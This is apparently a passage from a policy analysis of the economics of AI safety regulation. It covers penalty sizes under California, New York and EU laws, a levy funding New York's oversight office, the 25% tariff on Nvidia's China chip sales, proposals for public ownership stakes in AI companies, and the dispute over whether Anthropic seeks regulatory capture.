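A fixed maximum fine is more than a hundred times as great a burden on the smaller developer, while a maximum set as a share of revenue burdens both about equally, which is the main argument for the European method. SB 1047 fell in between because it tied fines to the cost of training, and bigger companies tend to have more expensive training runs. For a run that cost $1 billion, Anthropic would have risked a fine equal to about 13 hours of revenue for a first violation.

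These percentages understate what a company could have lost under the July text of SB 1047. The state could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. A court could have ordered a developer to shut down or delete a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and losing a $1 billion model would have cost far more than a $100 million penalty.

The American maximums are too low to deter a company that thinks only about money. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 1%, and finishing the required risk assessment would delay its release by a day. The delay would cost about $1.8 million in revenue, so the company would save money by releasing the model without the assessment and paying California $1 million. The expected saving would be even larger if the attorney general might not notice the violation.

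A penalty set this low can start to work like a fee. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness there roughly doubled, apparently because parents who had felt guilty about being late now felt that they were paying for a service. A frontier developer has more to lose than a late parent, because investors and recruits may care that a court has found it in breach of a safety law, and several violations could bring several penalties. But most of the deterrence would then come from embarrassment rather than from the money.

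Legislators in both states cut these penalties sharply, which suggests the penalties are not meant to raise money. A hundred maximum penalties would bring California $100 million, and the state spends more than $300 billion a year.

### Why a fee might grow

The more serious complaint is about the levy, because a company has to pay it even if it obeys every rule. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen argued that officials tend to seek larger budgets, which bring them staff, pay and influence. Voters normally hold them back, because a legislator who wants to enlarge an office has to raise taxes or take money from something else that voters like. If half a dozen AI companies pay for the office, enlarging it costs most voters nothing, and the companies can't easily avoid the levy by leaving a market as large as New York.

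The RAISE Act gives this argument some support because the office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could therefore require a new report, hire staff to review it and charge developers for their salaries. DWT points out that California's law doesn't give the responsible state agency such broad power to make rules.

The department has also expanded its regulation of virtual currency, another new field. Asrow told legislators that during her four years in charge of research and innovation, the department tripled its virtual currency staff and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. She presented both figures as achievements, but an AI developer could fairly take them as a sign that the department's AI staff and enforcement will grow in the same way.

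They are ambiguous evidence, though. Several large virtual-currency companies collapsed in 2022, some amid fraud, so the department may have had too few people before. The $200 million came from enforcement, not the levy, so a company could avoid paying it by following the rules. The RAISE Act also doesn't let the office keep the attorney general's penalties, so the office has one less reason to look for violations.

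Limiting the levy to costs prevents the state from making a profit, but it doesn't stop the costs from rising. The companies paying for the office are better protected by the New York legislature's annual vote on the department's spending and by their own ability to hire good lobbyists. A published budget for the office would help both legislators and companies. Legislators could also cap the levy as a percentage of revenue, which would protect a company at the threshold without limiting what Google pays.

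Even if the office grew substantially, the cost to the leading developers would be small. If Anthropic alone paid the whole $471 million proposed for the Department of Financial Services, including its supervision of banks and insurers, it would spend about 0.7% of a year's revenue at its recent pace. The more immediate danger may be that the office is too small, as its first full-time employee arrived only a little over three months before the act takes effect.

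### Who should pay for oversight

Supporters of the levy to fund the regulator appeal to the polluter-pays principle, under which those who create a risk and profit from it should pay to control it. If taxpayers pay instead, developers' products look cheaper than they are, and people who never use a chatbot subsidise companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Critics can answer that safety is a public good, so perhaps the public should share the cost. The comparison with pollution also depends on developers doing harm. A factory that fills a river with waste has clearly harmed its neighbours, but a careful developer may never hurt anyone.

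That reply is somewhat persuasive against a charge for damage, but much less so against a charge for inspection. Restaurants that have never poisoned a customer commonly pay for their health permits, because inspectors can't know which kitchens are clean until they look. With so much uncertainty about what frontier models can do, the case for making developers pay for inspections seems at least as strong.

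If taxpayers funded the office instead of developers, a budget of $6.5 million would cost each New Yorker about 33 cents a year, which they could easily afford. The state might even prefer this, since an agency that depends on a few companies for its budget could hesitate to do anything that drove one of them away. The levy on developers is therefore reasonable but not essential, and supporters of safety laws could give it up without losing much.

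### European fines on American companies

Europe's fines are large and draw stronger complaints that they are a disguised tax. President Trump told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that the EU's penalties on American technology companies were "a form of taxation". The next month he signed a memorandum against "overseas extortion" that threatened tariffs in response. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has paid several of the largest fines, put the total at more than $30 billion over ten or twenty years and compared the fines to a tariff.

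These complaints arose from competition, privacy and platform law, but the AI Act similarly lets the Commission base fines on a company's total worldwide revenue, so they could be much larger than any American safety law allows. Google's parent company had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so a breach involving a single AI model could in theory have cost it $10.5 billion. A low maximum would be more reassuring than the Act's general requirement that fines be proportionate to the breach, although companies can also ask the EU's courts to reduce them.

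American companies have paid most of the EU's biggest fines on technology companies. But most of the biggest technology companies in Europe are American, so even a fair regulator would fine them most often. A European company paying less for the same breach would be better evidence of bias against American companies. Outside technology, the Commission has punished Europeans too, fining a group of mostly European truck makers nearly €3 billion in 2016 for fixing prices.

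The fines add little to Europe's finances either. When the Commission collects a competition fine, the money goes into the EU budget and reduces what member governments have to contribute. By Zuckerberg's figures, American technology companies have paid an average of about $1.5 billion a year over twenty years, less than 1% of the EU's annual spending. The small sum doesn't rule out a revenue motive, but fines would be a slow and uncertain way to raise money, since companies often fight them for years and sometimes win.

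The critics have a stronger case when the rules are unclear. A fine differs from a tax because the company could have avoided it by obeying the law. If a company can't find out what the law requires until the Commission fines it, fines become an unavoidable cost of selling in Europe, and a tax with a known rate might be less harsh. Parts of the AI Act are open to this objection, such as the duty to reduce "systemic risk", which nobody can yet measure precisely. The Commission has partly answered the objection with a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply.

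### Where the word "tax" fits

None of the safety laws discussed here imposes, on its face, a tax in the legal sense. Companies pay the penalties in California, New York and Europe only if they break a rule. New York's levy comes closest to a tax because even companies that follow every rule must pay it, but the act limits the total to the cost of oversight.

The levy could still become a tax in practice. DIGIT does much more than oversee frontier models. Asrow described it as the state's central authority for digital safety and technological governance, and she introduced it in a passage about protecting people who work, pay bills and talk to friends online. According to the New York State Senate, the department can bill developers only for administering the RAISE Act. If half of DIGIT's employees work on something else, such as children's safety on social media, and the department still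 charges their salaries to AI companies, those companies will be paying for general public services.

Shared costs make this hard to spot. The same employee might handle an incident report from OpenAI and a complaint about a social network, in the same office. A developer billed $1.1 million couldn't tell whether it was paying a fee or a tax without seeing how the department had divided shared costs such as salaries and rent. The RAISE Act doesn't require the department to publish that calculation, though the Roslyn Harbor decision would allow a court to ask for the evidence behind it.

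People also use "tax" loosely for anything that makes a business more expensive to run, including staff time spent on paperwork. In that sense every safety law is a tax, but so is a rule that restaurants must wash their plates. The word fits much better when a government charges a company a percentage of its sales, regardless of what it costs to regulate that company.

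## Government revenue shares and ownership stakes in AI companies

New York can charge AI developers no more than it spends overseeing them, but the federal government has asked for far more than its costs. Since 2025 it has claimed a percentage of AI chip sales to China, and in 2026 both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, suggested that the public should own part of the AI industry.

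Critics call such arrangements profiteering. The charge is easier to test when it has two parts:

1. The government gains more from an intervention than the intervention costs it.
2. The gain changes what the government decides.

A state that fines a polluter far more than it spent on the investigation makes money, but it isn't profiteering if it would have imposed the fine without that gain. Officials rarely admit that money swayed them, so the most useful evidence is what they do when the state stands to gain more or less. If they forbid a sale and later allow it in return for a payment, although the danger is the same, the payment probably influenced their decision.

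Openly taxing AI companies to send cheques to households is different from using safety as an excuse to raise money, because voters can judge the tax by its declared purpose. The tax might still be unfair or too high.

### A quarter of the China chip revenue

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 because officials fear that the chips would strengthen China's military and its AI companies. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that met the rules, but in April 2025 the Trump administration blocked those too. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that in August the government let Nvidia and its rival AMD resume sales of two weaker chips, the H20 and MI308, in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Four months later, the government agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's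 much more powerful H200 in exchange for 25%.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees in December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50% of the company's China chip sales. Huang said he suggested 15% and Trump settled on 25%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that the company refused to pay the 15% under the first deal unless the law required it, and paid nothing on the few H20s it shipped (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*).

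A simple revenue share conflicted with two laws. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge fees for licence applications. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, had warned that a direct payment had no legal basis, and that the administration devised a tariff instead (The Intellectualist, 2026, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*). *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also suggests that the tariff may be a way around the ban on fees.

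The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the chips must enter the United States for laboratory testing before they can go to China. The tariff depends on this requirement, because the importer pays 25% when the chips arrive.

A court could still decide that this is in effect an export tax. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the tariff covers chips intended for customers outside the United States, so an importer owes it because the chips will leave the country. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was a percentage of the cargo's value and did not reflect their use of the harbour. Huang called the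 25% a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology", but the amount of work a laboratory does to inspect a chip doesn't depend on the chip's price.

The government could argue that the charge formally falls on imports, which it may tax. The companies that pay the charge are best placed to sue, but they have good reason not to anger the department that issues their licences.

The US government has probably collected several hundred million dollars from its 25% tariff on the Nvidia chips licensed for sale to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A quarter of that is $600 million, but the tariff applies to the chips' value at import, which may be lower than the sale price. Earlier sales were tiny. In *Trump got up to $1 billion from his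 Nvidia deal*, Taylor (2026), a critic of the president, puts the total at up to $1 billion and says the administration has never accounted for it, though it could easily prove him wrong by publishing a figure.

The US government may not collect more money from sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, because Beijing has restricted imports and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping. The Commerce Department still considers export applications one by one under a rule from January 2026, and has licensed nearly 580,000 of the chips. In an early forecast cited in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that the government would receive $6.5 billion, or about 0.13% of federal tax revenue.

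### Whether a security risk should have a price

The government restricted these chips because it thought them dangerous in Chinese hands. The objection to the deal is that a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. On this view, the government shouldn't sell permission to export the chips if the danger is real, and had no basis for restricting them if it isn't. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips".

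This is slightly too simple, because a danger can be real but small enough to accept in return for something else. The administration also gave a security reason for the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) states that Trump allowed them "to strengthen national security". Teter testified that Huang thought the older chip could help Nvidia compete in China with Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker. The argument is that Huawei earns less money to improve its own chips if Chinese developers keep buying American ones.

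But that reason fits badly with a tariff. If American sales weaken Huawei, a 25% charge that makes American chips more expensive helps Huawei. A charge might compensate for any harm the sales do to American security, but officials would then need to base the rate on an estimate of that harm, whereas Trump and Huang bargained over it.

The security conditions also look less firm than they could be. Evans reports that Teter sent draft licence terms to prospective Chinese buyers and passed their edits to Washington. Teter could not recall whether the licences required later inspections in China, and he had not started any.

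The deal clearly meets the first part of the test for profiteering, since reviewing licences can't cost anything like $600 million. The evidence on the second part is strong but mixed. Teter said the administration wanted more money for the Treasury from H200 sales, and Trump made the payment a condition. But Nvidia shipped some H20s without paying, and the government still bars its most advanced chips, the Blackwell and Rubin lines, from China, even though Huang said he would also pay 25% on Blackwell sales. Money seems to have influenced the terms for exporting an older chip without ending the controls.

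### The Intel stake

An ownership stake lets a government gain from a company over years rather than from each sale. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel, the American chipmaker. It paid $8.9 billion, using grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. It took no board seat and agreed to vote its shares as the board recommended, with limited exceptions.

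*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the stake was worth about five times what the government had paid. The government would have made none of that gain if it had paid out the grants without taking a stake. But one lucky purchase doesn't show that officials are good investors, and the administration has since announced deals with more than two dozen companies.

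The same government department can also have a role in both owning and regulating a company. The Commerce Department negotiated the government's stake in Intel, and it also decides which chips Intel may export.

### Three proposals for AI companies

The only detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, which companies would pay in shares, on any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. The tax would therefore apply to Nvidia as well as OpenAI. A company with other businesses would have to split off the AI part.

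The Treasury would end up with half of each company. In an example from American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would create 100 more and give them to the Treasury. The company would lose no cash, but each old share would represent half as much of the company. If the company was worth $1 trillion, its existing shareholders would lose $500 billion.

The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so a founder could not keep control through shares that carry extra votes. A new seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the Treasury's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allow. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without other shareholders suing them. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but could not pass one if all the other shareholders opposed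 it.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that a yearly payout of 5% would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would own half of the companies, and private investors would receive the same amount on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many of them make no profit, so the first cheques would probably be much smaller.

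Trump has described his own idea only in outline. In June he spoke of giving the American public "pieces" of the companies and making it a partner in them. Fortune (2026) reported that the talks centred on companies handing over shares voluntarily, with the returns funding public purposes such as household dividends. Around the time of Huang's testimony, Trump also told the New York Post that he had considered taking a stake in Nvidia.

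OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed a government stake to Trump in early 2025. By July 2026 he was suggesting 5% from each leading AI company, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A company might consider 5% worth giving up for protection against stricter rules, but OpenAI's stated aim was a "public wealth fund" in which every citizen has a stake.

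| | Intel, 2025 | Sanders's bill | Trump's idea | OpenAI's reported idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | About 10% | 50% | Not stated | 5% |
| Who holds the shares | Federal government | A fund in the Treasury | Federal government | A US sovereign fund |
| What the state pays | $8.9 billion in grants already awarded | Nothing | Nothing, if companies give shares | Nothing |
| Who votes | Government, mostly with Intel's board | An independent commission | Not stated | Not stated |
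| Who receives the returns | Federal government | The public, through payments and services | Possibly households | Citizens |

None of the three AI proposals fits the definition of profiteering on its face, because their supporters say openly that they want the public to share the money. The danger is that the state's shares could later influence its decisions about safety.

### Taxing AI in cash

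A government could also share the gains through an ordinary tax. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write.) At Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue, that would raise about $2 billion a year from the company, or roughly $6 per American. In June 2026 Amodei also wrote that taxes on "relevant companies", or a higher capital gains tax, could pay for a universal basic income. A 3% tax on today's revenue could not fund one, so he must have had much larger companies or much higher rates in mind.

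A company that trained a huge model but sold little would owe a great deal under a tax on computing power and almost nothing under a token tax. A computing tax might appeal to people who want to slow AI development, but it would fall on safety research as well as on work to build better models. The closest existing example is the 25% tariff on chips leaving the country.

Cash taxes have one clear advantage over shares because they give the government no votes in the company. But shares suit an uncertain industry better. A company that is losing money can still pay in shares, and if AI disappoints, the state's stake will be worth little and nobody will have overpaid.

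### Why the public might deserve a share

The best argument for a public stake is that people who never invested in a model bear part of its risk, so they should receive part of the reward. That risk to outsiders is also the externality that justifies safety laws.

That argument seems fair, but it supports sharing the gains in addition to safety rules, not instead of them. A dividend doesn't protect anyone, and it rises with a company's profits rather than with the danger the company creates. A careful, profitable developer would pay more than a reckless one that was losing money.

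Sanders's bill relies more on a claim about where AI came from. Its findings describe AI as a public resource that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs and computer code. The International Center for Law & Economics paper *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* objects that this confuses raw data with the skill and judgment that make data useful. Both contribute, but nobody has a good way to measure how much each does, so the claim doesn't justify a figure of 50% rather than 5%. Developers also trained their models on the work of people all over the world, but the bill would pay only Americans.

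Supporters also want a say in what the companies do. Wilkins and Tucker ask whether the public will have any meaningful say in how a few companies remake work and public debate. With ownership, the government could appoint directors, who see a company's plans before it acts on them, as regulators often do not. But the Illinois audits and California's proposed embedded evaluators suggest that Congress could get much of the same information by law.

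### Expropriation and political control

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that seizing half of a company's stock would violate this rule. Supporters answer that Sanders's bill creates a tax, which doesn't require compensation. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* points to a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case supports Sanders's position that a tax can be collected in something other than money. It offers less support for taking half of a company, because stock, unlike oyster shells, would give the government votes in choosing the company's directors.

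Existing shareholders would suffer the immediate loss, but the bill could also discourage new investment. Whenever a company sold new shares, it would have to give the Treasury the same number free. Suppose it raises $10 billion from investors for a data centre. The Treasury puts in nothing and still owns half of the company, including the data centre. Private shareholders therefore gain only if the data centre adds more than $20 billion to the company's value. A company that paid for the data centre out of profits would avoid the problem, because the Treasury would bear half the cost through lower dividends. But many AI developers have no profits, and these companies most need to sell shares.

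The threshold is also a problem, because a company would have to give up half its shares once its AI revenue passed $200 million. Many companies would stay small or split up to avoid this.

Critics worry at least as much about political control. Cato Institute (2026) warns that both Trump's plan and Sanders's could turn AI policy into "a vehicle for state control". In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the defence secretary had to threaten the company in public, and Anthropic could challenge him in court. A government with half the votes could have opposed the company's limits on military use in the boardroom.

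Sanders's bill offers some protection against this. The president would have to choose commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, no more than four of the seven could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for neglect or misconduct. But if one party controlled both the White House and Congress, its leaders would write the lists, and its members could hold four seats, enough to win a vote.

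The government would also own half of every leading competitor. American Action Forum notes that federal law generally stops one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, and doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordinating them. A common owner could ease fears of a race between developers, because it gains nothing when one of its companies beats another by cutting corners. Sanders says he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But a commission would seem to break the bill's ban on coordination if it told every company to slow down together, and slowing only one would let the others keep racing.

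### When the regulator owns part of the company

If a federal agency orders a developer to withdraw an unsafe model and the company's value falls by $10 billion, the government's loss depends on what it owns.

| Federal stake | Government's loss | Loss per American | Cut in a yearly 5% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | $500 million | About $1.50 | $25 million |
| 50% | $5 billion | About $15 | $250 million |

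Suppose also that the order removes a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the public $1.5 trillion. It then prevents $15 billion of expected harm, so it is worth giving even if the whole $10 billion counts as a loss to society. But there is a 99% chance that the accident would not have happened even without the order. The government's accounts would show the $5 billion loss but not the harm prevented, so the official who gave the order would have a hard time defending it at the next budget hearing.

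Owning shares could improve some of a government's decisions. A regulator that owns half of a company has a reason to consider the costs it imposes on investors, which it may otherwise ignore. A government that owned half of *every* developer would also lose less from an order against one company if the customers moved to a rival, since it would own half of the rival too. The conflict of interest is worse when a government owns part of one company and none of its competitors, as it would if Trump took a stake only in Nvidia, because it could then make money by regulating the competitors more strictly.

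The federal government would also have a new reason to override state laws. If California ordered a developer to stop a release, the federal fund would lose money, and Congress could prevent such losses by preempting California's law.

Keeping the shares away from the regulator would reduce its conflict of interest. Sanders's bill gives them to a separate commission, and the government could also accept only non-voting shares. But Congress, which writes the safety laws and would spend the fund's payouts, would still have a financial interest in the companies, as would voters who had come to expect $1,000 a year. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could find the money elsewhere.

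Norway's oil fund, worth more than $2 trillion, avoids much of this conflict. Norway taxes oil companies in cash and invests the proceeds in thousands of companies abroad, as Zuckerman (2026) describes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. If a Norwegian official closes an unsafe oil platform, the fund receives less new money, but the value of the shares it already owns barely changes. If the United States taxed AI companies and invested the money in other companies, it would share the wealth from AI and have far less reason to go easy on the companies that produced it.

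## Whether companies profit from being regulated

Critics accuse companies as well as governments of making money from AI safety. They say a leading developer asks for strict rules because it can afford to follow them and its smaller rivals can't. This is compatible with the complaint that safety laws burden developers, because a company can benefit from a rule that hurts it if the rule hurts its rivals more.

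### Why an industry might want rules

The standard form of this idea is the economist George Stigler's theory that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Stigler thought companies obtained regulation from politicians in return for votes and campaign money. The companies might want a subsidy, fixed prices, obstacles for newcomers or limits on a competing product.

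George Stigler argued that industries usually get regulation that benefits them, and he tested this theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads. Limits tended to be lower where railway freight travelled short distances, which is where trucks competed best. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so officials weren't only serving interest groups, but they do seem to have listened to the groups with the most to gain.

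Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 why such rules often have respectable supporters. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day each week without legal competition. The two groups never had to meet, and a politician could please both while citing only the Baptists' moral reasons. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, casting people who feared a catastrophe as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted protection from start-ups as the bootleggers.

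An engineer at an AI company may sincerely fear the technology and also own shares that would rise if a law held back a competitor.

### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

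Put step by step, the accusation is:

1. Anthropic frightens legislators about AI.
2. The legislators pass demanding rules.
3. Anthropic can afford to comply, but start-ups and developers of open models can't.
4. Anthropic keeps customers it would otherwise have lost to them.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that the company had supported SB 53's revenue threshold to protect start-ups and had "proposed an early version of it". He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense. This is only a partial answer, because some start-ups compete with Anthropic by training their own models instead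 of building apps on Claude.

By July 2026 the dispute had moved on to open models. Some critics said Chinese developers' models were tainted by stolen intellectual property. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks warned this label would scare American companies away from models they could legally download and improve, and said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He cited the coding company Cursor, which had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

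In August Amodei replied that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed this on the computing power it needs. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports this exchange and Sacks's prediction that models would wait in long queues for official approval. A queue could well favour the leaders, because a company with several models on sale can wait more easily than a start-up with one.

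When Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks asked why they needed the government's permission. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents the question as a test of sincerity. In Bolt's view, a company that believes in the danger can slow down today, and if it insists on a waiver or a new agency first, perhaps that is what it really wants. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for anything in return.

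One test of a company's sincerity is whether it already does what it asks the state to require. The test can't separate sincere companies from cynical ones when slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a rival, because both kinds would refuse. It works better for precautions that a company could easily take already. If the company asks the state to require one but doesn't take it, people have good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic passed the test on one point by promising to open itself to outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

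Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system as a way to discipline developers. Dickinson argues more broadly for relying on general law, which applies to everyone and gives a particular industry less to lobby for. But large companies can also afford better lawyers, and claimants still can't recover more than a company has. The European Union will have both kinds of rule, the AI Act and a revised liability law that covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

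### Whether the laws hurt rivals more

The charge against Anthropic holds only if the laws cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic, Anthropic shaped the laws, and the public gets little in return.

If complying with SB 53 cost a large developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be about 0.07% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $7 billion a year when Sacks made his accusation.

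| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt start-up | $400 million | Close to 0% |
| Developer just over the threshold | $500 million | 1% |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | $7 billion | 0.07% |
| Google's parent company | $350 billion | 0.001% |

The law leaves Anthropic worse off relative to exempt start-ups, and slightly worse off relative to Google, which can spread the cost over fifty times as much revenue. Anthropic gains only against developers that have crossed the threshold but are still much smaller than it is. If it earned 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it would have to win $25 million in sales from those few companies to recover its own costs.

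Another version of the charge rests more on a company's existing practices than on its size. A company that already publishes a safety framework spends little when the law requires one, while a competitor without one has to write it from scratch. This version may fit SB 53 better, since legislators largely wrote into law what the leading developers were already doing. But the competitor can write a modest framework, so the advantage is probably small.

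Anthropic's own proposal would have exempted fewer companies than California's law. In July 2025, Anthropic suggested that a transparency law might start at about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. For a company with $100 million in revenue, a $5 million compliance bill would take 5% of it. Sacks could fairly say that California's legislators protected mid-sized developers better than Anthropic's suggestion would have. Still, a company planning a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is unlikely to give up over $5 million in compliance costs. Kahn similarly points out that big restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

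Sacks has a stronger case on rules that affect open models. Anthropic sells access to its main models and doesn't publish their weights, so it would gain if publishing weights became legally risky. SB 1047's clause on altered copies could have had that effect, but SB 53 has no such clause. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" but also address their particular risks. Rules that address those risks could still hurt Anthropic's competitors.

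### Who shaped the laws

The changes that companies and their trade groups asked for mostly weakened these laws. If Anthropic had designed the laws to keep competitors out, its influence should have made them stricter.

| Bill | Companies in favour | Companies and trade groups against, or seeking changes | Main changes before the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic, cautiously and after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz | No new agency; no penalties before a harm or an imminent threat |
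| SB 53 | Anthropic | The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European arrangements to count | No independent audits; fewer reportable incidents |
| RAISE Act | Anthropic and OpenAI, after the governor's amendments | NetChoice, which asked for a veto | Lower penalties; no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk |

Anthropic clearly influenced legislation in California. Senator Wiener said he had accepted several of its proposals for SB 1047, but the company had asked him to drop the new regulator, the part of the bill that could most easily have grown into a licensing office. It later gave SB 53 useful support. Its role in New York was smaller. In June 2025 Clark said Anthropic had no position on the RAISE Act and worried that the bill's fines could hurt smaller companies.

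"Principally responsible" is therefore an overstatement. SB 53 also grew out of Wiener's earlier bill and the report by Governor Newsom's experts, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in supporting the Illinois law. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching a group's wishes doesn't prove that the group captured the regulator. Legislators may already have intended to do what the group wanted.

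It is harder to tell whether the public gets little in return. The state laws probably reduce the risk only modestly, which seems to support Sacks's charge. But their benefits are modest because they require so little of developers, and laws that require so little can't keep many competitors out. The charge would be more plausible against a strict law with small benefits, such as a licensing system in which inspectors delayed every new model without being able to tell which ones were dangerous.

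### Companies that want weaker rules

Economists also use "capture" for the opposite case, when an industry gets rules weakened or blocked. There is more evidence of this kind of capture by AI companies. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* observes that large parts of the technology industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might", although the bill covered only a narrow class of models.

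*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Both conditions must hold, so a good law that companies lobbied for isn't capture. In January and February 2024, the researchers conducted 17 interviews with specialists in AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

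Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted that it mattered. One said that barriers to entry are irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other thought AI companies weren't seeking protection because they had not yet turned their technology into a successful business. That reason no longer holds, given how much Anthropic now earns from its models.

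The interviewees thought companies influenced policy mainly by setting the agenda, for example by persuading officials to discuss how to test a model before anyone had asked whether it should be released. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, ordinary lobbying in 13 and the funding of academic research in 10. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample is small, and the interviews came before the main fight over SB 1047, so the study is better evidence of how companies influence policy than of how much influence they have today.

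A company can also use safety research to discourage regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, studied company statements and legal texts and found two ways protective technology can do this. A company can use the technology to escape an existing rule, for instance by training a model on synthetic data and arguing that privacy law doesn't apply because the data describe no real person. It can also use the technology to influence rules that legislators haven't yet written.

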